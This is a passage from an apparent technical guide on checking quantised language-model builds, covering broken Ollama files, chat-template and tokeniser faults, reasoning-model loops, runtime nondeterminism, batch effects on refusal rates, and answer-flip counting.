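| MultiJail (English), safe | 92.9% | 0.0% |
| MultiJail (English), unsafe | 6.9% | 0.0% |
| MultiJail (English), invalid | 0.2% | 99.8% |
| Do-Not-Answer, successful attacks | 5.4% | 100% |
| HEx-PHI, successful attacks | 9.3% | 100% |
| SafetyBench, multiple-choice accuracy | 66.6% | 35.8% |
| StereoSet, stereotype score (ideal 50) | 50.1 | 49.7 |
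| CrowS-Pairs (English), stereotype score (ideal 50) | 60.9 | 43.6 |

The build's safe and unsafe rates on MultiJail both fell to zero, so a reader who saw only the safe rate would wrongly conclude that it had lost all its caution. On the two attack tests, the classifiers labelled as harmful every reply they scored. An automated judge can therefore label gibberish harmful, and its verdict on such text is hard to predict.

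The bias scores are more worrying because they don't look wrong. Both bias tests compare the probabilities a model assigns to different sentences, so they yield a score even when the model can't write. The StereoSet score stayed close to ideal, and the CrowS-Pairs score moved nearer to 50, which counts as fairer. StereoSet also includes a check for sense, which measures how often the model prefers a related continuation to an unrelated one, but that rate fell only from 66.9% to 66.2%.

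Al Hakim and colleagues left this build out of their later analysis. They attribute the failure to spikes in the activations, which earlier researchers had found in models with gated MLPs. That can't be the whole explanation, since Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B also have gated MLPs and SmoothQuant did them little harm.

### The Ollama census

Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, uses llama.cpp and has an official library of ready-made files. In August 2026, Patodiya tested 305 files from 15 model families in that library, of which 291 were quantised and 14 were 16-bit. These were all the files from those families that held a chat model able to write code, stated the model's precision and took up at most 8 GB.

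The test used 15 tasks from HumanEval+, a set of 164 short Python exercises with automatic checks. Patodiya had already run 24 versions of Qwen2.5-Coder on the full set, and 23 of them worked. The 15 tasks came from the 39 that all 23 working versions had solved. The tasks have to be this easy because, if they had been drawn at random from all 164, at least one working version would have failed the test in 94% of draws.

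Patodiya flagged any file that solved fewer than 9 of the 15 tasks, then compared it with the same model's files at 6, 8 and 16 bits. A flagged file became a suspect if it solved at most 2 tasks while the median for those other files was at least 8. Patodiya then tested the suspects on all 164 tasks and classed those that solved fewer than 10% as non-functional.

Seven files, or 2.3% of the total, did not work. All seven were 2-bit or 3-bit builds of models with at most four billion weights. The library had only 48 such builds, so about one in seven did not work.

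| File in the library | Perplexity relative to the original | Tasks solved, of 164 | Solved by builds with an importance matrix |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, Q2_K | 5,700 times | 0 | 104–113 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, Q3_K_S | 80 times | 0 | 13–30 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, Q3_K_M | 29 times | 0 | 76–89 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, Q3_K_L | 32 times | 0 | 77–86 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, Q2_K | 27 times | 0 | 34–37 |
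| Llama-3.2-1B, Q2_K | not measured | 0 | not tested |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Q3_K_S | not measured | 6 | not tested |

To find the cause, Patodiya downloaded the original weights of the Qwen and Phi models and quantised them without an importance matrix, since the library's files contained no record of one. The four Qwen files matched these rebuilds in all 434 tensors (the arrays that hold the weights) and gave identical answers to all 15 tasks. The Phi file matched in all 197 tensors once Patodiya stored 32 of them in the type used in the library's file. The five files were therefore exact results of a quantisation recipe that did not work for these models, rather than corrupt files.

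An importance matrix made three of the four Qwen levels usable. The best 2-bit build came within 19 tasks of the library's 4-bit file, which solved 132. Part of Phi's gain came from storing the 32 tensors at 3 bits instead of 2, as current versions of llama.cpp do. This raised the score from 0 to 21, and the importance matrix raised it further to 37. Patodiya did not rebuild the two Llama files, whose original weights are behind a licence, so the cause of their failure is unknown.

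The same recipe produced working builds of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B. The library's 2-bit and 3-bit files of this model also matched rebuilds made without an importance matrix, and they solved 13 to 15 of the 15 tasks. Someone comparing the two sizes at Q3_K_M would have found a working 1.5B model and a useless 3B one, even though both were made with the same tool and settings. A recipe that works for one model can therefore fail for another from the same family, so every build needs its own test. The 0.5B model doesn't show how the larger models behave at low bit widths either, because its rows are 896 weights long and do not divide evenly into the 256-weight blocks of the low-bit formats. llama.cpp therefore stores many of its matrices in 4-bit types, and its files labelled as 2-bit or 3-bit actually use 5.4 to 5.9 bits per weight.

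#### How the first version of the study got the cause wrong

In the first version of the study, Patodiya compared the failing Qwen and Phi files with another distributor's files of the same models and levels. Those files worked, so Patodiya concluded that the library's conversions were defective. But the other distributor had used an importance matrix, so the files differed in method as well as source. A reader on GitHub suggested calibration as a possible cause, and the rebuilds confirmed it. The comparison files for Llama had also failed, and Patodiya initially took this as a sign that the model itself collapses at such low precision. The later version does not settle whether it does.

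A reference file can also mislead if it is a copy of the file being tested. Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, also had identical copies of the failing Phi file under two unrelated names, and a third upload with the same tensors. Someone who tested one of these might have taken its failure as independent confirmation.

Mistakes like this can make a problem with a recipe look like a limit of low precision. Patodiya points to SynConfRoute, another 2026 study, which ran the 2-bit Qwen2.5-Coder-3B through Ollama on a code-completion test, measured a score of 0%, and attributed the result to the precision level. SynConfRoute may have used the same file, though Patodiya has not confirmed this.

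### Missing templates and tokeniser settings

Developers train chat models on text in which special markers separate the user's message from the model's reply. The pattern of markers is the model's *chat template*, and a model file normally includes a copy. Patodiya also tested 22 files from volunteers. Two of them, a 3-bit and a 4-bit build of DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, had no template, so Ollama used a generic one that did not match the format the model had learned.

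The two files solved 5 and 6 of the 15 screening tasks, whereas Ollama's own builds solved 14 at both levels. In 28 of the 30 answers, the model went on to invent further turns of conversation. On the full set, 87% and 96% of the replies ran to the token limit. When Patodiya supplied the correct template without changing the weights, the scores rose from 16 to 98 and from 18 to 101 out of 164 tasks. Without that test, the effect of the missing template would have looked like severe damage from quantisation.

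A file can also lack information about how to split text. Before the software turns text into tokens, a *pre-tokeniser* cuts it into chunks, using rules that differ between models. In Ollama's library, 26 of the 305 files did not state which rules to use, so llama.cpp applied a default. Twelve of these files were versions of DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B. For that model, the default changed 6% to 8% of the prompt tokens, mostly around indentation and spacing, and 59% of the model's answers were not valid Python. Each of the twelve files solved between 1 and 6 of the 15 tasks.

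The missing setting is an obvious possible cause, but Patodiya does not name it as the cause because the other 14 files without it worked. The screen also missed this problem because the model's 16-bit file did as badly as the others, solving 16 of 164 tasks. Comparing the others with it shows no loss, so none of the twelve files counts among the seven failures. An evaluator should therefore also compare the 16-bit original with the scores its developers published. For this model, they reported 65% on the original HumanEval, using their own prompt.

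### Loops in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out their working before answering, so their replies are long and they have more chances to get stuck in a loop. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (Alimaskina, Rudas and colleagues, 2026) tested 2-bit GPTQ builds of two Qwen3 models on 500 mathematics problems, with up to 32,000 tokens for each reply. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 92.4% to 17.2%, and 90% of its replies contained loops. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 93% to 65%, and 18% of its replies contained loops.

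In some of these replies, the model gave an answer and then kept checking or restating it without stopping. In others, it began looping before it gave any answer. An accuracy score alone can't separate these cases from ordinary mistakes, because the scoring program counts a reply without a readable answer as wrong.

The problem largely disappeared at 4 bits. Alimaskina and colleagues also ran the 8B and 32B models in NVFP4 with 4-bit activations. Both models finished their reasoning in at least 99.9% of cases, and average accuracy fell by 3.9 points for the 8B model and 0.9 points for the 32B.

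Other studies of small Qwen3 models found loops at very low precision. In *Right On Q* (2026), the original 1.7B and 4B models gave almost no repetitive wrong answers in mathematics, but such answers were much more common at 2 and 3 bits. *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) tested Qwen3-0.6B at 2.79 bits after training it to imitate the original, which is gentler than plain rounding. On harder mathematics problems, 95% of its replies used up the token limit and 70% ended in repetition, compared with 27% and 12% for the original. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) also describes severe looping in unquantised reasoning models. A build's loop rate is therefore hard to interpret without the original's rate on the same prompts.

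*Reasoning Again with a Quarter of the Experts* (Jha, 2026) found no loops from quantisation alone in Ornith-1.5-122B, a model whose layers each contain 256 small sub-networks, or *experts*, and use only a few of them for any token. On 120 programming problems, neither the 2-bit nor the 4-bit build ended any reply in a loop. When Jha removed three quarters of the experts from the 2-bit build and left the rest unchanged, 44 replies ended in loops.

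These results are compatible if large models tolerate 2-bit rounding better than small ones, as the difference between Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B suggests. The 2-bit formats also differed, so size may not be the only reason. Small models risk looping at 2 bits, but an evaluator who finds loops should also check whether the build has been pruned. Jha's unpruned builds reached the token limit 11 and 8 times without looping, so a reply that reaches the limit may just be long.

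#### Why loops persist

Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, explain why a model that has started to repeat itself often can't stop. The chance that a loop lasts for another *m* repetitions is the product of the chances of completing each one. If each repetition has a 99% chance of leading to another, the loop has a 37% chance of lasting for 100 more. In the eleven models they measured, the model's preference for the repeated text generally rose with each repetition. Under greedy decoding, another repetition is certain once the repeated token is the most probable one at every position, so the loop continues to the token limit. Random sampling can break the loop. Alimaskina and colleagues found that it cut the loop rate of the 2-bit Qwen3-32B from 29% to 18%, but made little difference to the 8B model.

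Looping also depends on the type of prompt. Chen and Wang tested quantised builds in llama.cpp and found that requests for structured output, such as tables or lists of records, caused loops in 21% of replies from Qwen3-4B and 16% from Llama-3.1-8B. For prose, the rates were 0% and 7%. They did not test the 16-bit originals, so these figures don't isolate the effect of rounding. But a build that passes a check with short questions may still loop when an evaluation prompt requires a long list.

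Repetition penalties can stop many loops, but they can also change the results. DRY, a penalty widely used in software for running models locally, lowered accuracy on mathematics problems by 2.5 to 14.2 points, because derivations have to repeat expressions.

### A checking procedure

The checks below start with the cheapest, and each misses some failures that another can catch.

1. **Read transcripts.** Put 30 to 60 of the build's replies next to the original's replies to the same prompts, using the software and template planned for the evaluation. If 5% of a build's replies are broken, a random 30 will contain none of them about one time in five, and a random 60 about one time in twenty. Include some long replies and some structured ones. Reading for fluency alone will miss lost meaning, so a few prompts should have answers that the reader can verify.

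2. **Compare perplexity with the original's** on the same text. In Patodiya's measurements, the 4-bit builds were within about 5% of the original, and a threshold anywhere from 10 to 25 times the original would have caught all five broken builds that Patodiya measured. But Patodiya chose this range after seeing the results, and a build can have a much smaller increase and still be badly damaged. Singh and colleagues found two 2-bit builds whose perplexity had risen by 45% and 48%. The first lost 4% of its definitions and the second 44%. The test can also raise false alarms, since a 3-bit Qwen build with six times the original's perplexity still solved 76 of 164 programming tasks. Ordinary text contains no chat markers, so this check will not reveal a missing template.

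3. **Run about 15 easy tasks that the original solves.** Fewer than 9 correct is a reason to investigate, and 2 or fewer suggests that the build has collapsed. Patodiya gave further tasks to 66 files that had passed the screen and found none that was non-functional, although the sample was too small to rule out a failure rate of up to about 10%. A pass does not rule out serious damage. The 2-bit Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B passed with 13 of 15 but solved only 10 of 49 other tasks, against 28 for a 4-bit build. Python exercises also say little about conversation, so an evaluator of chat behaviour should add easy questions of the kind the evaluation will use. If every build fails the same task, the scoring program may be at fault. One of Patodiya's 15 tasks initially failed for every file because its tests ran out of time, and correcting this cut the number of flagged files from 50 to 39.

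4. **Count truncated and repetitive replies**, for the original as well as the build. Patodiya's repetition score is six times the count of the most frequent six-word sequence, divided by the number of words. A reply of 300 words that contains one such sequence 15 times scores 0.3. Flagging every file with a truncation rate or an average repetition score of at least 0.3 caught four of the seven broken files, along with six others, four of which were the faulty DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B. It missed three files whose replies were short and tidy but useless. For loops in long replies, Jha checks whether the end of the text consists of the same passage several times over. This rule caught 72 of 74 runaway replies and would have wrongly stopped 2 of 360 good ones. The token limit must be generous, because a short one cuts replies off before a loop becomes visible.

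5. **Check the template and tokeniser.** Print the exact text that the software sends to the model, and compare it with the format in the developer's documentation. Then compare the tokens that the software produces for a few prompts with those from the original's own tokeniser. Invented chat turns in the transcripts are a strong sign of a wrong template. If the score recovers with the correct one, the fault was not in the weights.

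6. **Rebuild a failing file from the original weights**, with the same recipe. Patodiya counts the published file as defective if it solves at most 2 of the 15 tasks and the rebuild solves at least 5, and at least 4 more than the file. If the rebuild fails too, the next step is to add an importance matrix and change nothing else. A recovery points to the recipe. If the build still fails, the model may not tolerate that precision, or another calibration method may be necessary.

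A researcher who can get the original weights may prefer to build both models from them, which removes any doubt about the recipe. The first five checks are still necessary, because the recipe that broke Qwen2.5-Coder-3B was standard.

### Reporting incoherent replies

Even a build that passes these checks will produce some broken replies, which need their own category. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), the judge labels each reply as refusal, deflection, compliance or incoherent, using the last for replies that are empty, garbled or cut off before any content. *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026) goes further and separates replies that misunderstand the request from those that give too little evidence to judge.

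A reply can be partly broken, as when a model gives usable harmful instructions and then starts repeating itself. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) counts such a reply as compliance, and uses its repetition label only when the reply contains neither harmful help nor an effective refusal. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) has a separate label for gibberish mixed with harmful content. Either rule works if the evaluator chooses it in advance and applies it to both the original model and the quantised build.

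The choice of denominator can reverse a conclusion. When Al Hakim and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B harmful requests in Arabic, they found these rates:

| Label | Original | 4-bit AWQ build |
|---|---:|---:|
| Safe | 31.9% | 24.7% |
| Unsafe | 21.4% | 11.1% |
| Invalid | 46.0% | 63.8% |

The build clearly gave more invalid replies than the original, but these results don't reliably show whether it became more or less safe. Safe answers fell by 7 points as a share of all replies, but rose from 60% to 69% as a share of valid replies. The first comparison includes the extra invalid replies, and the second is unreliable because the requests that received valid replies may differ between the original and the build.

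*Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* includes repetitive and uncertain replies in the total but counts them as neither refusals nor harmful compliance. Evaluators who do the same can report the rate of each label over all prompts, for the original model and for every build. If the rate of incoherent replies rises by ten percentage points and the refusal rate falls by five, the fall may only mean that some prompts the original refused now get incoherent replies.

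## Holding hardware, software and settings fixed

Two runs of the same model file can produce different text, even with greedy decoding. If the original model ran on one machine and the 4-bit build on another, some outputs would differ even without quantisation. An evaluator therefore has to keep the *runtime* (the software and hardware that run a model) the same throughout a comparison, or measure how much changing it affects the outputs.

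### Why identical weights can give different outputs

Most calculations inside a language model use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of significant digits. The computer rounds after each addition, so the total can depend on the order of the additions. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with the numbers 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in *bfloat16* (bf16), a 16-bit format in which many developers publish their models. The next value above 1 in this format is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 then gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 then gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1.

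Each output of a layer is a sum of many products, often thousands. A GPU, the type of processor that usually runs these models, divides this work among many cores using routines called *kernels*. Software often processes several inputs together as a *batch*, and *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) explains how the size of the batch can change the order of addition. In a large batch, each core has enough work to compute whole sums by itself. In a small one, some cores would be idle, so the kernel may split each sum between several cores and add the partial totals at the end. The sums for the same input can therefore round differently in a batch of 1 and a batch of 32. The order can also differ between GPU models, because the software chooses different kernels for them.

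### Determinism and batch invariance

Software is *deterministic* if repeating exactly the same run gives the same output, and *batch-invariant* if an item gets the same output whatever else is in its batch. The usual kernels for running language models are deterministic but not batch-invariant, so outputs can vary on a shared server, where the batch depends on how many other requests arrive at the same time. When Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, the results were identical to the last bit, although many people attribute varying outputs to non-determinism caused by GPU cores finishing in an unpredictable order.

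Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large Alibaba model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with greedy decoding and got 80 different replies. The first 102 tokens were the same in every reply, but then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 replies were identical. These kernels were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 in a separate speed test.

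Kaya repeated a run with the 16-bit models and got identical text, which shows that the setup was deterministic. To test for batch invariance, an evaluator also has to shuffle the items or change the batch size.

### How much 16-bit results vary

Yuan and colleagues ran models on twelve combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, with greedy decoding in bf16. On 500 mathematics problems, the standard deviation of accuracy across the combinations was 0.8 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.9 for Llama-3.1-8B. If each model ran on a randomly chosen combination, this variation alone would give the gap between their scores a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. Reasoning models vary more because their replies are longer. One distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had a standard deviation of 9 points on a 30-problem exam, where a single problem is worth 3.3 points.

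More precise arithmetic reduces the variation. After the leading digit, bf16 stores 7 binary digits, float16 stores 10 and float32 stores 23. That reasoning model's replies differed on over 90% of the 500 problems in bf16 but on only 2.2% in float32. Float32 takes about twice the memory and running time of bf16.

Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, compared three Nvidia GPUs. In bf16, at least one pair of GPUs produced different text for 67% of school mathematics problems with Llama-3.2-3B and 71% with Qwen3-4B. Between two GPUs, the margin between the two most probable tokens typically moved by 0.06. Only about 1% of positions had a margin below 0.1, but a reply contains many positions. If each token has a probability *p* of changing, then

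**chance that a reply of *L* tokens changes = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*L*.**

The measurements imply that the chance of a change at each token, *p*, is roughly 0.3%, which gives a 300-token reply a 59% chance of changing. With calculations in float32, the text differed on at most 0.51% of problems.

A judged label changes much less often than the text. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, varied the batch for three chat models with one to three billion weights. Automated scoring recorded a changed label on 0.51% of safety items. One reviewer checked 63 candidate changes and found that only 17 were genuine, which lowers the estimate to about 0.16%. Many of the others were reworded refusals that the scoring program had misread. When Kadadekar reran 55 items whose scores had changed, 22 changed again with standard kernels and none did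 with batch-invariant kernels. At 16 bits, the batch can therefore change whether a model refuses a particular prompt, but it should hardly affect the refusal rate of most models.

### Differences between programs

The choice of inference engine, the program that runs the model, can matter much more. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) compared several engines using the same weights, prompts and decoding settings, and found that benchmark scores differed by up to 16.6 points. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), which summarises the results, reports that this largest difference came from a reasoning model on school mathematics, and that the success rate of jailbreak prompts differed by up to 8.9 points. The jailbreak difference is almost as large as the 10.3-point change that Kaya measured between Llama-3.2-3B and its 4-bit build.

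Some of these differences came from numerical error and some from default settings that an evaluator can correct. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference Backend* (2026) notes that programs can differ in how they fill in the chat template, split text into tokens, set the sampling parameters and process the output. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, switching only the component that computes attention within the same program changed the text for 39% to 55% of prompts.

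A template can also change the prompt without anyone editing it. Llama 3.2's template normally inserts the current date. Cooper and colleagues found that when a set of runs continued past midnight, the new date alone made up to 37.6% of problems look as if the GPU had changed the output. Qwen3-4B's template contains no date, so in a comparison of these two models, a date change would affect only Llama. Setting the date to a fixed value prevents this.

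### The batch effect in LLM.int8()

All these effects occur without quantisation, and some quantised formats are much more sensitive to the batch. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) tests how the measurement method affects the apparent harm from quantisation in eight chat models with fewer than two billion weights. It compares float16 originals with builds in the 8-bit format LLM.int8() and the 4-bit format NF4.

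In the batch experiment, six of the models assigned probabilities to one correct and one false answer for each of 500 questions, and the more probable answer counted as the model's choice. The questions were run in their original order, sorted by length, in random order, and with each question-and-answer pair alone. Repeating the same arrangement gave identical results, so LLM.int8() was deterministic. Rearranging the batch changed 0.8% to 6.4% of the 8-bit choices, compared with at most 0.6% in float16.

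Rearranging the batch changed 57% to 119% as many choices as quantising from float16 to 8 bits did, depending on the model. In two models, it changed more. A ratio near 100% does not mean that quantisation had no effect. The two kinds of change may overlap, since an item with nearly tied answers can flip for either reason. But if the original and the 8-bit build ran in different batches, a list of flipped items would not show which ones flipped because of quantisation.

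Padding had a similar effect. To process texts of different lengths together, software pads the shorter ones with dummy tokens that the model is supposed to ignore. When Abbas and colleagues ran single questions through three models with and without padding, it changed 2.2% to 5.6% of choices at 8 bits and at most 0.4% in float16. A batch size of one avoids both padding and the influence of other items.

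#### Tracing the cause to rounded activations

Two steps of LLM.int8() could cause this dependence. One is the rounding of activations to 8 bits. The other is the selection of the dimensions that stay at 16 bits. The software makes that selection from the activations of the whole batch, so one text can change how it treats another. Abbas and colleagues separated the two steps by changing the threshold above which an activation counts as large:

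| Setting | What happens to activations | Choices changed by batch | Choices changed by padding |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Default threshold (6) | Large ones stay in float16, the rest become 8-bit | 0.8–6.4% | 2.2–5.6% |
| No selection | All become 8-bit, each row on its own | Up to 5.8% | Up to 7.4% |
| Threshold near zero | Practically all stay in float16 | At most 0.6% | At most 0.4% |

Without the selection step, the batch still affected the scores of five of the six models, and padding affected all three models tested for it. When the activations stayed in float16, both effects fell to the level of the original model. Rounding the activations is therefore enough to cause these effects, but the experiment does not show how much the selection step adds at the default setting. The sixth model, SmolLM2-1.7B, gave identical scores in every batch without the selection step, but removing the step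 also damaged the model: 17.2% of its choices differed from those in float16, compared with the usual 4.8%.

Rounding can turn a tiny difference into a large one. If the 8-bit levels are 0.05 apart, an activation of 0.0749 becomes 0.05 and one of 0.0751 becomes 0.10. Adding the same numbers in a different order can easily cause the initial difference of 0.0002, which rounding increases to 0.05 before the next layer receives it.

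NF4 avoids this problem because it rounds the weights once and calculates in float16. Rearranging the batch changed at most 0.4% of its choices, and padding changed at most 0.2%. These results do not apply to every 4-bit build. Some llama.cpp operations also round activations to 8 bits, as Kurt noted, and Abbas and colleagues did not test llama.cpp formats. An evaluator can check such a build by shuffling the items and rerunning it.

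#### Stable refusal rates with unstable replies

Abbas and colleagues also had three models answer 520 harmful requests in batches of eight, once in the original order and once shuffled. For SmolLM2-1.7B in float16, 92% of replies were identical in the two orders, and one switched between refusal and non-refusal. At 8 bits, 4% were identical and 35 switched. Of those 35, 15 were refusals only in the original order and 20 only in the shuffled order, so the switches nearly cancelled out in the total number of refusals. Quantisation raised the refusal rate by 9.2 percentage points in one order and 10.0 in the other.

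The refusal rate of Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model, was similarly stable, although 50 labels changed at 8 bits and 7 in float16. Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 99.8% of the requests in float16, which left almost no room for its labels to change, but only 81% of its 8-bit replies were identical in the two orders. The batch effect may therefore matter little in studies that report only the overall refusal rate, but it matters much more when researchers count changed items or examine individual replies.

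### Two different 16-bit formats

Researchers often call the unquantised model "16-bit" without saying whether it ran in bf16 or float16. Between 1 and 2, float16 has eight times as many values as bf16, but it cannot represent numbers larger than 65,504, whereas bf16 has almost the same range as float32. Converting a model's weights from bf16 to float16 usually changes them very little. Running the model's intermediate calculations in float16 is riskier, because a large activation can exceed the limit and become infinite. Switching between the formats is a change of precision, even though both use 16 bits.

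Google released Gemma-3 in bf16, but Abbas and colleagues ran it in float16 to match the other models, then checked the effect. The two versions of Gemma-3-1B agreed on at least 96.9% of items in every combination of test and scoring rule, so changing the format alone changed up to 3.1% of answers. When bf16 replaced float16 as the reference, the measured effect of 4-bit quantisation kept its direction and statistical significance in 12 of 14 comparisons, but its direction or significance changed in the other two.

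Gemma-3's base version, which has had no chat training, can fail more severely. When Jihoon Jeong (2026) ran it in float16 for *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, invalid numbers appeared from about the twelfth of its 26 layers onwards. Jeong did not establish the cause. Overflow is plausible, and running the model in bf16 would test this explanation.

NF4 stores weights in 4 bits, but the calculations run in a 16-bit format that the user chooses. If the original model runs in bf16 and the quantised build calculates in float16, the difference between their outputs reflects both the quantisation and the change of 16-bit format. The simplest solution is to run both in the format the developer published.

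### Separating precision from method and settings

Jeong's study also shows how changing several things at once can mislead readers about which model quantisation affects more. The study examines directions in a model's activations that correspond to emotions such as "afraid" or "proud". For each setup, Jeong calculated how similar every pair of emotions was, then used a correlation to measure how well two setups agreed on the order of these similarities. A correlation of 1 means the order was the same, and 0 means the two orders were unrelated.

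In earlier work, Jeong extracted the directions from 8-bit versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B while the models wrote stories. The new study used float16 and mostly extracted them while the models read short passages. Because both the method and the precision had changed, Jeong reran the story method in float16, matching eight settings to the earlier work, including the prompts, the number of samples and the layer.

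| What differs between the two setups | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Method only (reading or writing) | 0.091 | 0.355 |
| Settings only, within the writing method | 0.019 | 0.033 |
| Precision only (float16 or 8-bit) | 0.215 | 0.527 |
| Method and precision together | 0.409 | 0.325 |

In the last row, quantisation appears to have disturbed Llama slightly more than Mistral. With the method and settings held fixed, the order reverses, and Mistral's correlation is less than half of Llama's. The settings appear to matter even more than precision, yet two studies could both describe their method as "generation-based" without mentioning their settings.

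The direction of these results is more convincing than their size. The study used two models and an 8-bit format, so it doesn't show what would happen at 4 bits. It also doesn't report a repeated float16 run of the story method, so we can't tell how far the correlation falls below 1 when precision stays the same. Since the 8-bit results came from the earlier study, other differences between the runs may have lowered the correlation too. The row for settings is the least certain, because the paper gives two conflicting definitions of one of the setups it compares.

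### A procedure for separating the runtime from the rounding

Suppose the original runs in Transformers, a popular Python library for language models, and the 4-bit build in llama.cpp. The evaluator should also convert the original to a 16-bit llama.cpp file and run that. The total difference then splits into two parts:

**build in llama.cpp − original in Transformers = (build − original, both in llama.cpp) + (original in llama.cpp − original in Transformers).**

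The first bracket is the effect of quantisation and the second is the effect of the runtime. If the original model refuses 62% of requests in Transformers and 56% in llama.cpp, and the quantised build refuses 53% in llama.cpp, then quantisation accounts for only three of the nine percentage points. Both models in a comparison need this check, because a program may handle only one model's template correctly.

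The evaluator should compare the original, unquantised models before looking at any quantised results. Once the prompts and their tokens match exactly between the two programs, the evaluator can compare the log-probabilities of the first output token. When Abbas and colleagues divided a float16 batch into two smaller ones, no log-probability moved by more than roughly 0.1, so differences of that size are probably numerical noise. A difference of 1 or more on many prompts would suggest a wrong template, a different number format or a bug.

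Jeong made a similar check on activations, using two tools to extract emotion directions from Llama 3.2 3B. The two sets of directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.999998, where 1 means the same direction. Generated text rarely matches that closely, so the evaluator should compare the scores of the two originals as well as their wording.

If the originals disagree, the evaluator should change one setting at a time until the cause is clear. Running the original twice without changes tests determinism, and running it again with the items shuffled tests batch invariance. The number of outcomes that change between these runs is the background level for judging any later difference between the original and a build.

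For the main runs, Abbas and colleagues recommend a batch size of one for LLM.int8() comparisons, or at least the same batches and padding at every precision. A server that combines requests automatically can use a batch-invariant mode instead. vLLM, the engine Kadadekar used, has one, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes another for the SGLang engine. If the work has to be split between two machines, each model should run at each precision on both, with the same items. Running one model on each machine would mix the difference between the machines into the difference between the models.

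### Settings to record

Other researchers can repeat a comparison only if they know how it ran, and many papers omit this. According to *Inference for Reasoning Models*, a survey found 9,018 machine-learning papers that ran language models locally. Among those that released no code, only about 36% named the engine. The appendix by Abbas and colleagues is a good model for what to report:

| Setting | What to record | Example from Abbas and colleagues |
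|---|---|---|
| Model file | Revision of the original and a hash of each quantised file | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, revision 989aa79 |
| Quantisation | Format, tool and options | NF4 from bitsandbytes, without rounding the scales |
| Number format | Format used for calculations | float16 |
| Software | Version of every tool | PyTorch 2.8, CUDA 12.8, Transformers 4.57, bitsandbytes 0.50 |
| Template | Full prompt as sent to the model, including any date | Each model's own template, with one user message |
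| Sampler | Decoding method, temperature, penalties, seed and token limit | Greedy, at most 64 new tokens |
| Context length | Longest input allowed, and the treatment of longer ones | Inputs cut to 512 tokens |
| Batch | Size, order and padding | Batches of 8, padded on the left |
| Device | Type and number of processors | One Nvidia A10G |

A file hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents, shows whether two people used exactly the same build, even if the name hasn't changed. The other settings should be read from the running program where possible, because a configuration file may omit defaults that the program adds.

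## Counting how many outputs changed

When the original model and the quantised build run under the same conditions, an evaluator can compare their outputs item by item. The number of changes depends on the unit counted. A *token flip* is a position in a text where the most probable next token changes, and an *answer flip* is a question where the final answer changes. Some researchers count only answers that switch between right and wrong, which leaves out switches from one wrong answer to another.

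### How accuracy stays level while answers change

Suppose a model gets 600 of 1,000 four-option questions right, and its build answers the same questions:

| Original's answer | Build gives the same answer | Build changes to the right answer | Build changes to a wrong answer | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Right | 570 | – | 30 | 600 |
| Wrong | 347 | 28 | 25 | 400 |

In an invented example, 83 answers change, 58 of them between right and wrong, but accuracy falls only from 60.0% to 59.8%. The rates of change are close to real ones. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) found that a 4-bit version of Llama 2 70B changed 5.0% of the original's right answers on MMLU and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

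That paper introduced flips, answers that switch between right and wrong, as a measure of how compression changes a language model. It tested six quantisation schemes on seven tasks, using chat models that are now old. Accuracy stayed within about two points of the original, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. Only 8-bit GPTQ caused almost no flips. The paper argued that accuracy measures what a model can do, but that a compressed model meant to replace the original should also be judged by how much it differs from the original.

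Gains and losses nearly balance, even though any change to a right answer makes it wrong and only one of the three possible changes to a wrong answer makes it right. This is because models are usually less sure of their wrong answers, so those change more often. When a wrong answer changes, it becomes right more than a third of the time, because the three remaining options are not equally likely.

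The balance fails once rounding does serious damage. Khan and T (2026), in *One Model, Two Precisions*, applied plain rounding to Qwen3-0.6B, with one scale and offset for every 128 weights, and gave each copy 8,398 multiple-choice questions:

| Bits | Accuracy | Answers that differ from the 8-bit copy's |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 8 | 49.5% | – |
| 6 | 49.8% | 15.8% |
| 5 | 47.3% | 32.4% |
| 4 | 36.8% | 50.6% |
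| 3 | 24.6% | 74.3% |

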